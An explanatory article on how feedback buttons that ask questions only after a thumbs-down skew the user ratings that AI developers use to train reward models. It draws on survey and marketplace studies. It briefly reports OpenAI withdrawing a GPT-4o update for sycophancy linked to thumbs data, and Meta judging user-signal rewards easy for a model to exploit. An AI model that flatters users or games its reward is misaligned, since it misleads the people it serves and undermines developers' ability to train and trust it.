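# How asymmetric feedback buttons and follow-up questions skew the data used to train AI assistants

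## How a click on an answer becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Clicking is optional, and the companies that run the assistants keep the clicks and may use them to train later models. In many products, a thumbs-up requires nothing further, while a thumbs-down opens a form for explaining what went wrong. An *asymmetric feedback interface* is any rating design in which positive and negative ratings differ in effort, follow-up questions or the detail recorded. If such a difference changes who clicks or which button they choose, the data will not accurately reflect what users thought of the answers, and a model trained on the data may learn the error.

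How much of the error survives depends on what developers do with the click. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, reads that the answer is about four days, and clicks the thumbs-up. The developer logs the click with the conversation and can turn it into a label, typically a 1. The developer then uses that label, along with many thousands of others, to train a second model that only scores answers. Those scores guide the assistant's training, which makes answers like the one about rice more likely.

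### What the developer keeps

Companies usually collect more than the click itself. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a consumer user of Claude clicks either thumb, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID and may then use the conversation to analyse the service, do research, study user behaviour and train models. Users of Google's Gemini can keep their chats out of model improvement by switching off a setting called Keep Activity. But according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if they then send feedback, they also send the last 24 hours of their chats, which Google may keep for up to three years once its staff have reviewed them. Microsoft receives only the choice of thumb until a Copilot user presses Submit in the feedback pane.

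For some users, clicking a feedback button also gives the company permission to train on the conversation. People can opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training, but under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs click still allows the company to train on the whole conversation. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly rules out training on business customers' Claude chats by default, except for conversations that users rate, though the owner of an organisation's account can turn the rating buttons off. Rated conversations are therefore nearly the only ones from these users that can enter training, so a skew in who clicks affects which conversations a model can learn from as well as how they are labelled.

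These policies grant permissions. They do not tell anyone how often a company trains on a rating, or how.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Human opinions enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. After its first training on internet text, a language model only continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one such model continued an unfinished sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

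Developers turn a model like this into an assistant in stages. They first fine-tune it on examples until it follows requests. They then collect *preference data*, records of which answers people liked or preferred. They use these records to train a *reward model*, which takes a conversation and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

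In the classic version, paid workers supply the preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the reward model is trained on which answer in each pair ranked higher. Even these paid labels were noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, a rate Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such an open-ended task.

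The user with the rice question had no screening, no instructions and nothing to compare the answer with.

| | Paid annotator | User of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Two or more answers to one prompt | Usually one answer |
| Judges | Mostly other people's questions | Their own question |
| Works from | Written guidelines | Whatever matters to them |
| Silence | Rare, mainly when a task is unclear | The normal case |
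| Leaves behind | "This answer is better than that one" | Up, down or nothing |

User feedback also has advantages over contractors' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors, who had not written the prompts, may have misread what the customer wanted. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They built a training method for Meta's assistant around user reactions because they think annotators working from guidelines do not represent the product's users well. A user knows whether the answer about rice settled the question. But a developer who relies on users gives up control over who gives feedback and under what conditions, including the design of the buttons. Lambert, in a version of the textbook dated September 2026, calls the design of such interfaces more of an art than a science, because researchers have not studied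 well how subtle changes to them affect what users do.

### Two ways to fit a reward model

Training a model means making a number called the loss as small as possible. Comparisons and single ratings need different losses, so a skewed interface harms training differently depending on which kind of feedback it collects.

For comparisons the standard choice comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired contests from 1952. Let $x$ be the conversation, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected, and $r$ the score. The loss for one pair is

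$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the other, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is small, about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

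A single rating offers no second answer to subtract. Developers who want to learn from it train a *user-signal reward model*, which predicts a user action such as a thumbs-up. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use both kinds of model. Their loss for a user signal is the ordinary one for yes-or-no questions:

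$$L_{\text{binary}} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

Here $u$ is the score, and $s$ is 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the user did. Across many similar cases, the best score is the *log-odds* of the signal, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of cases with a 1. If 80% of the labels on answers like the one about rice are 1s, the score settles near 1.39, and if 90% are, near 2.20.

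In the pairwise loss, anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, such as a generous user or a question that puts people in a good mood. The binary loss doesn't cancel these effects, so anything that raises or lowers the rate of clicking affects the score, whether it comes from the answer, the topic, the user or the form that one of the buttons opens.

The training signal also depends on which answers a developer labels 0. One option is to keep only rated answers and label thumbs-up 1 and thumbs-down 0. Han and colleagues instead used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that a user can attach to a message. They labelled every message in the training data 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so nearly all the zeros are messages that users didn't react to. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they over-sampled messages with hearts to make up 100,000 of a million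 examples.

How clicks are converted into labels determines which interface faults affect the model. A user may dislike an answer but skip the thumbs-down to avoid the form that follows. The answer then looks better than it should in data that compares thumbs-up with thumbs-down, but in data that labels everything except one positive reaction as 0, it gets a 0 either way. A user who clicks thumbs-up just to avoid the form would corrupt both kinds of data.

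### From scores to behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step. The company gives the model a prompt, collects its responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Han and colleagues used a simple variant. They had the model generate four answers to each prompt, used the reward model to select the best one, and trained the model on that answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

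Developers can also use scores before reinforcement learning begins. Nie and colleagues generated several candidate replies to each prompt taken from real traffic, scored them, and added the best one to the examples for ordinary fine-tuning if it cleared a threshold. In this procedure, known as rejection sampling, a model that predicts thumbs-ups helped rank the candidates. The team did not use that model in reinforcement learning because they judged user signals too easy for a model to exploit. The main reward at that stage came from annotators' comparisons.

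User clicks are thus one signal among several, and developers seldom publish how much weight they give them. Han and colleagues, who did, weighted a reward model for helpfulness at 0.7 and one for safety at 0.3, both trained on annotators' judgements. They then added the model of heart reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to compare the results. These figures come from one experiment at Meta, where Nie and colleagues made a different choice. OpenAI has said that it used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it withdrew for *sycophancy*, the tendency of an assistant to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. It said that the relative weighting of signals shapes how the model behaves, but gave no weights. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives aggregated thumbs selections as an example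 of what Copilot's models can learn from, without further detail. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the whole process. An outsider can work out which way an interface should skew the data, but mostly has to guess how much that skew affects a commercial assistant.

### Launch decisions and the search for failures

Skewed clicks can affect an assistant through training. They can also influence which model a company releases and which faults its staff notice, even if no click is used to train a reward model.

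Before a release, developers run A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it compares, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. At Meta, the reward model can replace part of this testing. Han and colleagues computed the average predicted rate of heart reactions for ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the predictions with the results of live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they recommend using the score as a release criterion alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

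The reward model predicts clicks very well, with a correlation of 0.95, but the evidence that clicks track satisfaction is weaker. The same team found that a ten-point rise in a new user's first-day thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and a ten-point rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. The clicks therefore carry some information, but people who already like a product may both click and come back. The analysis controlled for factors such as first-day activity but cannot rule this out.

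A/B tests are partly protected against an asymmetric interface. Both groups see the same buttons, so a follow-up form that deters the same share of thumbs-downs in each group doesn't change which model ranks higher. This protection fails when the new model changes which users click.

Companies also use rated conversations to find things to fix. At Google, trained reviewers read feedback to identify and address problems, and Microsoft says that specific information about what users experienced helps it resolve issues more quickly. Under its *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for developers, Google uses thumbs ratings, written comments and votes between answers to improve products and models. The form that follows a thumbs-down is useful here because an explained complaint gives an engineer somewhere to start, while a *bare click*, a rating without a reason, gives almost nothing. But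 some problems go unreported. Users who won't fill in a form may have different problems from those who will, and users give a thumbs-up to errors that please them. For example, a trusting user might have clicked thumbs-up even if the assistant had wrongly said that cooked rice keeps for ten days.

### Three asymmetries

The two buttons can differ in three easily confused ways. *Unequal effort* means that one rating takes more clicks, typing or time than the other. *Unequal follow-up* means that only one rating brings up a *follow-up prompt*, a question or form asking for the reason. *Unequal explanation* means that the records of one rating include reasons more often, or in more detail.

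They often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Copilot stores the choice of thumb before the user submits anything, so if a form appeared after only one thumb, the follow-up would be unequal, but users could ignore it and keep their rating. A product that discarded every thumbs-down with an unfinished form would add unequal effort. If both buttons opened the same text box but mainly annoyed users wrote in it, the explanations would be skewed even though the buttons worked the same way.

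Each also affects a different part of the data. Effort changes *response propensity*, the probability that a user with a given opinion of an answer will rate it at all. A follow-up prompt can change the rating itself once users have learned to expect the prompt. Unequal explanation can distort what a developer learns from the clicks even if every count is correct. Nie and colleagues include written feedback among the user signals they tried to predict, because they take a comment to indicate that the response needs improvement. Under that reading, three sentences of thanks for the advice about rice would count as a complaint.

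## What assistants ask after a thumbs-up and after a thumbs-down

Joule, the assistant in SAP's business software, has all three asymmetries. According to SAP's undated *Feedback* design guidelines for Joule, a user who taps the thumbs-up sees only a brief confirmation. A user who taps the thumbs-down gets a panel with a set of reasons, a text box and a Submit button. A reason is required, but "Not specified" is already selected when the panel opens, so a user can complain by tapping the thumbs-down and then Submit, without typing anything.

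Joule submits a thumbs-down only after the second tap. If the user closes the panel, taps outside it or drags it down before then, Joule drops the rating but saves any reason or comment they had entered, in case they tap the thumbs-down again. Suppose 100 people tap the thumbs-up on the answer about rice, another 100 tap the thumbs-down, and 30 of the second group close the panel. SAP would record 100 positive ratings and 70 negative ones, or 59% approval, even though readers were evenly split. The 30 is invented, since SAP's guidelines give no figure for how many people abandon the form.

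### Design rules from software companies

Many software companies publish design systems, which are libraries of ready-made interface parts with instructions for using them. These systems show what a company intends, though individual products may depart from them.

*Generative AI feedback*, also undated, is part of Amazon's design system, Cloudscape, and calls for follow-up questions only after a thumbs-down. The first tap already counts as a choice. The thumb fills in, a label confirms the selection, and a box then appears with a list of reasons and an optional text field. Users can dismiss the box and carry on, so a thumbs-down takes the same effort as a thumbs-up for anyone who ignores the questions. Cloudscape doesn't specify what a product should store when a user dismisses the box, so two products that follow it could log the same behaviour differently.

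SAP's *AI User Feedback* covers AI features in the company's other apps. There too, a thumbs-up goes through immediately. A thumbs-down may also go through immediately, or it may open a second screen for reasons and comments, which each product team can make compulsory or optional. A user on that screen can still tap the thumbs-up, and SAP then records a positive rating. SAP allows this for people who change their minds, but if the questions are compulsory, it is also the quickest way to get any rating recorded.

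Businesses use Google's Dialogflow CX toolkit to make customer-service bots. According to Google Cloud's *Answer feedback*, people chatting with such a bot can give a reason for their rating only if they choose the thumbs-down. Google Cloud's reference for the stored data, last updated in June 2026, also defines the reason record as an explanation of a thumbs-down, with up to ten labels and a comment. On that same reference page, Google asks its own readers for reasons after either rating, with options such as "Solved my problem" for a thumbs-up and "Hard to understand" for a thumbs-down.

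Smaller companies make similar choices. In September 2026, *Give feedback on responses* from MobileAction, which sells tools for marketing apps, showed that its assistant opens a list of six problems when a user dislikes an answer. Witivio, whose chatbots run inside Microsoft Teams, has the most lopsided design. According to its undated *Manage Feedbacks*, a comment is optional after a thumbs-up but mandatory after a thumbs-down.

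Two other companies treat both thumbs the same way. In the *Feedback* component from ServiceNow, which sells software for help desks and other office services, clicking either thumb opens a small panel with a list of reasons and a text box. ServiceNow tells designers who want to change the list to work with their machine-learning scientist. GitLab, a platform for building software, proposed having no form after either thumb. Its *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback* adds two fields to the record of each chat, showing which thumb the user clicked and when, so GitLab would not learn the reasons for either rating.

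### ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot

The best-known assistants seem to treat the two ratings more evenly than Joule does, at least according to help pages and tutorials. Copilot in Word, Excel and the other Microsoft 365 apps opens a pane after either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, asking what the user liked or what went wrong. If the user ignores the pane, Microsoft receives only the rating, which is of little use beyond counting unless Microsoft can match it to a prompt and answer it holds elsewhere.

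Gemini's buttons read "Good response" and "Bad response". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user may then select a reason or write a comment, and needs to press Submit only for this extra feedback, so a good or bad rating alone takes one tap. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, cannot add anything to the rating, so the explanations come mostly from people using Gemini privately. The help page is undated and still refers to the older Gemini Advanced plan, so the screens may have changed.

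The most detailed descriptions of Claude's feedback dialogs come from Guideflow, a company that makes software tutorials. In its *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, last updated in March 2026, the thumbs-down opens a dialog with a menu of issue types, a text box for explaining what was unsatisfying, and a Submit button. In its undated *How to give positive feedback on a response in Claude.ai*, the dialog has only a text box and a Submit button. Both ratings therefore take at least two taps, and choosing an issue type adds two more. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic uses a dialog box to tell people giving feedback that it may train on their conversation, which may be another reason to show satisfied users a dialog too.

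ChatGPT's feedback controls have changed several times. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reproduces screens from May 2023 and May 2024. In the earlier version, either thumb opened a comment window with checkboxes for whether the answer was helpful, true and harmless. In the later one, a thumbs-down brought up ready-made reasons instead. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI*, an undated report from a site that tracks unreleased features, describes a test in which users could tap a reason without opening the full form.

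At one point some users had no thumbs-up button. In *ChatGPT-4 defaults to lazy*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user misses the button but welcomes a new thumbs-down option for reporting that the model had been lazy. In another undated thread, *Suggestion for Improving Thumbs-Up/Thumbs-Down Feedback System*, users complain that OpenAI has merged the two thumbs into one menu, so that a rating takes two clicks instead of one. The extra click applies to both ratings, so it probably reduces the number of ratings without directly favouring either kind.

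OpenAI's Playground, where developers try out its models, is more asymmetric than any of these designs. The 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes only a thumbs-down button, which appears if an organisation has agreed to share feedback. A developer who clicks it can then send OpenAI the conversation so far. This is a reasonable way to collect failures, but it cannot produce a *positivity rate*, the share of thumb clicks that are thumbs-ups.

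The table counts the fewest taps that get a rating recorded. A dash means that the published description doesn't settle the number.

| Interface and date | Taps, up / down | Asked after thumbs-up | Asked after thumbs-down | What is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joule, undated | 1 / 2 | Nothing | Reason (required, but preselected), comment (optional) | Thumbs-down only after Submit |
| SAP's general pattern, undated | 1 / 1 or more | Nothing | Reason and comment (team decides if required) | If the second screen opens, thumbs-down only after Submit |
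| Cloudscape, undated | 1 / 1 | Nothing | Reason and comment (optional) | Up to the product team |
| Dialogflow CX, June 2026 | 1 / 1 | Nothing | Reason and comment (optional) | Rating, with reasons for thumbs-down only |
| MobileAction, September 2026 | 1 / – | Nothing | Reason (one of six), comment (optional) | Feedback for the product team |
| Witivio, undated | – / – | Comment (optional) | Comment (required) | Rating and comment |
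| ServiceNow, undated | – / – | Reason and comment | Reason and comment | Details after Submit |
| GitLab proposal, undated | 1 / 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Thumb and time, added to the chat record |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, undated | 1 / 1 | What the user liked (optional) | What went wrong (optional) | Thumb alone, with prompt and answer after Submit |
| Gemini, undated | 1 / 1 | Reason and comment (optional) | Reason and comment (optional) | Rating and conversation |
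| Claude, March 2026 (thumbs-up undated) | 2 / 2 to 4 | Comment (optional) | Issue type, comment (optional) | Rating and whole conversation |
| ChatGPT, May 2023 | – / – | Comment and checkboxes | Comment and checkboxes | Rating and any comment |

The dates matter because a new rating screen can change the numbers even when the product stays the same. Microsoft redesigned the survey that appears after some Teams calls, putting thumbs, a list of problems and a comment box on one screen. Microsoft (2025) warned customers that reports of poor calls might rise because more users would report problems, without any decline in the service. AI developers face the same difficulty if they combine thumbs data from before and after a redesign.

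### Who uses ChatGPT's buttons, and for what

In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about what they did with these controls. They recruited them through social media, technical forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. 76% had used the thumbs, 63% had rated a regenerated answer against the original, and 29% had written a comment. These percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general, because over three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and the researchers had screened the Prolific recruits with questions about chatbot use and feedback.

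ChatGPT offered a comment box after either thumb, yet at most 38% of the people who had used the thumbs said they had ever written in it. Most ratings can therefore go unexplained even when a design invites explanations equally. The survey doesn't show whether people wrote more often about bad answers, because Cooper and Zafiroglu counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down together.

They then analysed the interface with a framework from Jenny Davis, which describes what a technology requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows. ChatGPT encouraged quick ratings and comments about performance. It demanded that people use the product before commenting on it, discouraged them from discussing their feedback with one another, and refused changes to submitted ratings. Among people who wrote comments, the most common motive was to contribute to AI development. Social or ethical concerns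 were the least common of the motives listed.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue from this that the buttons limit the public's role in AI development. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for reports of harms and new risks, and ran a competition for free-form feedback with prizes of $500 in credits. Later it relied on buttons and short forms, whose results are easier to use in training. In their view, getting more people to click wouldn't solve the main problem, because users would still be judging individual outputs, with no say over what the systems are for, and people who are affected by ChatGPT but don't use it would have no button to press. They want companies to hold ongoing discussions with affected groups, for example through workshops in education, healthcare and journalism.

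Their account of what the interface permits is convincing and barely depends on the survey. The claim that the interface steers users towards performance has weaker support. The survey had no comparison group with different controls, and people who use ChatGPT for help with an essay may care mostly about performance whatever the buttons look like. But their point about format applies to the lists of reasons that follow a thumbs-down. Once OpenAI offered "lazy" as a reason, it could count complaints of laziness. A complaint that fits none of the reasons ends up under "Other" or in a comment, if the user writes one.

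### Why designers ask only after a thumbs-down

SAP and Amazon don't explain in their guidelines why only a thumbs-down leads to questions. But designers' remarks about feedback forms suggest two reasons: failures need diagnosis, and people dislike being interrupted.

A follow-up question is useful after a thumbs-down because the click alone doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a slow or offensive one. MobileAction tells users that "the date range was wrong" helps its team more than "bad answer", and it uses the feedback to decide what to fix first. If staff have time to read only a few hundred comments, they will probably find more to fix in complaints than in praise.

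This justifies offering a form, but not discarding the rating, as Joule does, when someone declines to fill it in. Even without explanations, a developer could see where to look from a cluster of thumbs-downs on answers about food storage. Thumbs-ups need explanation too. Microsoft's *Enable enhanced user feedback for Copilot and related experiences*, written for users of its finance and supply-chain software, describes a dialog that asks for a written comment after either thumb. Microsoft's reason is that thumbs alone give it "limited actionable data", which is as true of praise as of complaints. A developer who wants more answers like the rice one needs to know whether the user liked it because it was correct, because it was short, or because they were pleased to hear the leftovers were still good.

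The argument about interruption is weaker. Cloudscape warns that too many questions can overwhelm people, who then avoid giving feedback or abandon it midway, and that the answers benefit the product team and not the user directly. This is a good reason to keep forms short, but it applies at least as much to dissatisfied users, who have already had a bad answer and now face extra work. In GitLab's *Use positive/negative sentiment feedback component for AI comment feedback*, a designer worries that even an optional form could get in the way of capturing general sentiment, a concern that applies to both ratings. Annoyed users may be more willing to explain themselves than contented ones, which would support asking only them, but none of these companies publishes the completion rates needed to check this.

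A form after a thumbs-down also lets users catch accidental taps, a benefit the guidelines don't mention. ChatGPT users have complained on OpenAI's forum that the thumbs are so close together that they hit the wrong one and can't undo it. In Joule, someone who taps the thumbs-down by accident can close the panel without submitting a rating, but an accidental thumbs-up is submitted immediately. This pushes Joule's ratings further towards approval.

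## Which answers get rated and which get silence

Users leave most answers unrated. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that software developers at Google rated only about 0.6% of the replies they got from an in-house coding assistant in spring 2025. On Meta's assistant, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. A low rating rate does little harm in itself, because a small share of millions of replies is still plenty of data. But the data becomes skewed when people who like an answer are more or less likely to rate it than people who don't.

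Suppose 10,000 people read the answer about rice and 8,000 of them like it. If 2% of the people who like it and 4% of the others click a button, the developer receives 160 thumbs-ups and 80 thumbs-downs. The positivity rate is 67%, although 80% of readers liked the answer. Now suppose a form puts off most of the unhappy readers who would have clicked, so only 1% of the unhappy readers do. The developer receives 160 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, and the positivity rate is 89%.

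The general rule is short. Let $q$ be the share of readers who like an answer, $a$ the response propensity of those readers, and $b$ the response propensity of everyone else. If everyone who clicks picks the thumb that matches their opinion, the positivity rate $P$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{a}{b}$$

Selective rating therefore shifts the log-odds by $\ln(a/b)$. When unhappy readers click twice as often as happy ones, the shift is −0.69, which lowers the rice answer's log-odds from 1.39 to 0.69. The number of readers doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more clicks doesn't remove the error. In *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on online reviews, Sterner (2026) similarly says that more reviews reduce random noise but may make selection bias worse.

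A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could correct the data by giving more weight to the kind of rating people tend to withhold, a method called propensity weighting. But the developer can't work out either number from the thumbs alone. A positivity rate of 67% could mean that 80% of readers liked the answer or that 50% did, depending on who clicked.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what causes them. Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a rating has nothing to do with anyone's opinion, as when an app shows the buttons to a randomly chosen tenth of its users. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on what the developer has recorded. People on phones may rate less often than people on laptops, but if happy and unhappy users of the same device are equally likely to click, the developer can analyse each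 group separately and get the right answer.

Ratings are *missing not at random* if the chance that a rating exists depends on what the rating would have been, even after the developer has taken everything on record into account. In symbols, let $R$ record which ratings exist, and let $X_{\text{obs}}$ and $X_{\text{mis}}$ be the ratings people gave and the ones they would have given. For data missing at random,

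$$P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$$

and for data missing not at random this equation fails.

The usual methods of fitting a model ignore missing ratings. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) shows that this is harmless if ratings are missing at random but leads to biased estimates if they aren't. The usual tests can miss this bias. Researchers typically set aside some of the ratings, train the model on the rest, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside. But if people rate selectively, both sets have the same skew, so a model can predict the test ratings well and still be wrong about the answers nobody rated.

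To learn what silent users thought, researchers need opinions that weren't volunteered. Marlin and colleagues collected them by asking people to rate songs they hadn't chosen.

### Songs that people chose to rate

Their study took place in August and September 2006 on LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. Marlin and colleagues gave each participant 30-second clips of ten songs, picked at random from a set of 1,000, and asked them to rate every song. They then compared these ratings with those the same people had volunteered earlier, using the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs in the set.

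Fours and fives were many times rarer among the randomly assigned songs. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the study and outside it, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so people hadn't simply become stricter.

Of the participants, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Nearly two-thirds agreed that their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

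These answers suggest that the shortage of high ratings came mostly from what people heard, since the gap between loved and hated songs is too small to make fours and fives many times rarer. As Marlin and colleagues point out, LaunchCast listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so they had fewer chances to rate music they didn't. Something similar may happen with AI assistants if people keep asking about subjects the assistant handles well and take their other questions elsewhere. Listeners also had a reason to rate that an assistant's users lack, because a low rating could improve their own station, whereas a thumbs-down usually does nothing for the person who clicks it.

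Yahoo! later released a version of the data, and researchers still use it to test methods for incomplete ratings. It contains about 300,000 volunteered ratings from 15,400 people. According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), some people rated nearly two-thirds of the 1,000 songs and others only 1%. A model that treats every rating equally therefore learns mostly the tastes of the people who rated the most songs.

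*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compared prediction methods on the volunteered and the random ratings separately. The average error was lower on the random ratings, although there were far fewer of them. It is hard to tell from this how much selective rating harms predictions, because each test used ratings of the same kind as the training data, and the random ratings may just be easier to predict, since so few of them are fours and fives. Marlin and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training models on volunteered ratings and having them predict the random ones. The predictions improved significantly when the model explicitly accounted for how opinions affect the decision to rate.

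### Reviews from people with strong opinions

Neutral listeners on LaunchCast were the least likely to rate, and shoppers seem to behave the same way. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) examined about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of some 80,000 books, DVDs and videos, collected in 2005. In each category, between 72% and 78% of the reviews gave four or five stars. For most products, the ratings formed a J, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five. Even products that averaged three stars had few three-star reviews, since their average came from people who loved them and people who hated them.

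To test whether customers really were so divided, the team gave a randomly selected pop album, *Mr. A-Z*, to 66 students and asked all of them to review it on a website that looked like Amazon's. Sixty did. Only 3% of them gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, while on Amazon almost half of the album's reviews had five stars and 17% had one. The students' average was 3.12, against 3.54 on Amazon.

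Hu and colleagues explain the J-shaped distribution of ratings with two kinds of selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the average. Among buyers, those with strong opinions are more likely to write a review, which leaves fewer ratings in the middle.

Their experiment supports this account but can't separate the two effects. The students hadn't bought the album, and many may have had no interest in that kind of music. Indifferent listeners would give moderate ratings even if every buyer on Amazon wrote a review. Students who felt more passionately about their review also said they would be more willing to post it on Amazon, with a correlation of 0.62. This is better evidence for the effect of strong opinions, though it measures only what the students said they would do.

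Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may capture even fewer moderate opinions than star ratings do, because neither button means "adequate." Someone who finds the advice about rice correct but long-winded has to overstate their approval or disapproval, or leave no rating.

### What silence meant on eBay

People who leave no rating can be dissatisfied more often than satisfied. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held on eBay in 2002. Buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Buyers did so in 68% of auctions, and 99% of their ratings were positive. Yet the US Federal Trade Commission was receiving more fraud complaints about internet auctions than about any other kind of online transaction.

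Dellarocas and Wood estimated the opinions of traders who stayed silent by using the fact that both the buyer and the seller could rate each sale. They assumed that traders either reported their experience truthfully or said nothing. The sales that both sides rated showed how often a good experience for the buyer went with a good one for the seller. They combined this with the numbers of sales that only one side or neither side rated to estimate how often traders with each kind of experience stayed silent. They also used the timing of the ratings, because traders usually know sooner that a sale went well than that it went badly.

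| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of rating the seller, if the seller hasn't yet rated the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

At these rates, 1,000 buyers would leave about 534 positive ratings, five neutral ones and five or six negative ones, so 98% of the ratings would be positive. Almost all the missing complaints are from mildly dissatisfied buyers. The rate for very dissatisfied buyers is much less certain than the others. Its confidence interval is 52% to 97%, and the estimate from a simpler version of the model was 41%.

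People stayed silent partly because the other side could rate them in return. When a seller had already given a positive rating, satisfied buyers became more likely to return it, and mildly dissatisfied buyers became even less likely to mention their problem. But very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain. Dellarocas and Wood suggest that these buyers no longer feared retaliation because the seller had already given its only rating.

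The estimates assume that buyers rated honestly. If some mildly dissatisfied buyers posted positive ratings out of politeness, the true satisfaction rate was below the estimated 79%.

An AI assistant can't rate its users, so they don't have to fear retaliation or return a favour. The silence of mildly dissatisfied traders is more likely to carry over to AI assistants, because a small annoyance is seldom worth any effort. If a thumbs-down opens a form, a furious user may fill it in anyway, but someone who found the rice answer slightly unhelpful probably won't bother. Dellarocas and Wood wanted eBay to publish how many of each trader's sales had received no rating. The companies that run AI assistants could use their logs to publish how many answers received none.

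### BlenderBot 3

The fullest public record of clicks on a chatbot's messages comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet. Meta put it on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. A thumbs-up required nothing more, whereas a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical", and then a text box. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) analysed the first three and a half months of data, which included 227,637 conversations and almost 2.8 million messages from the bot.

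Thirty-one percent of users rated at least one message. They gave a thumbs-up to about 2.3% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to about 2.2%, so someone looking only at the clicks would conclude that the chatbot pleased people about half the time. Xu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, with three voting on each. The crowdworkers considered 83% of the bot's messages good.

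Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge samples of messages that users had liked, disliked or left unrated. Combining these verdicts with the number of clicks makes it possible to estimate how often users rated good and bad messages. For example, users liked 51,338 messages, and crowdworkers judged 89.7% of a sample of these good, so about 46,100 of the thumbs-ups went to good messages. The same calculation for each type of click gives this table:

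| Crowdworkers' verdict | Bot messages | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Either thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2,249,600 | 46,100 (2.0%) | 27,200 (1.2%) | 3.3% |
| Bad | 495,500 | 5,300 (1.1%) | 28,600 (5.8%) | 6.8% |

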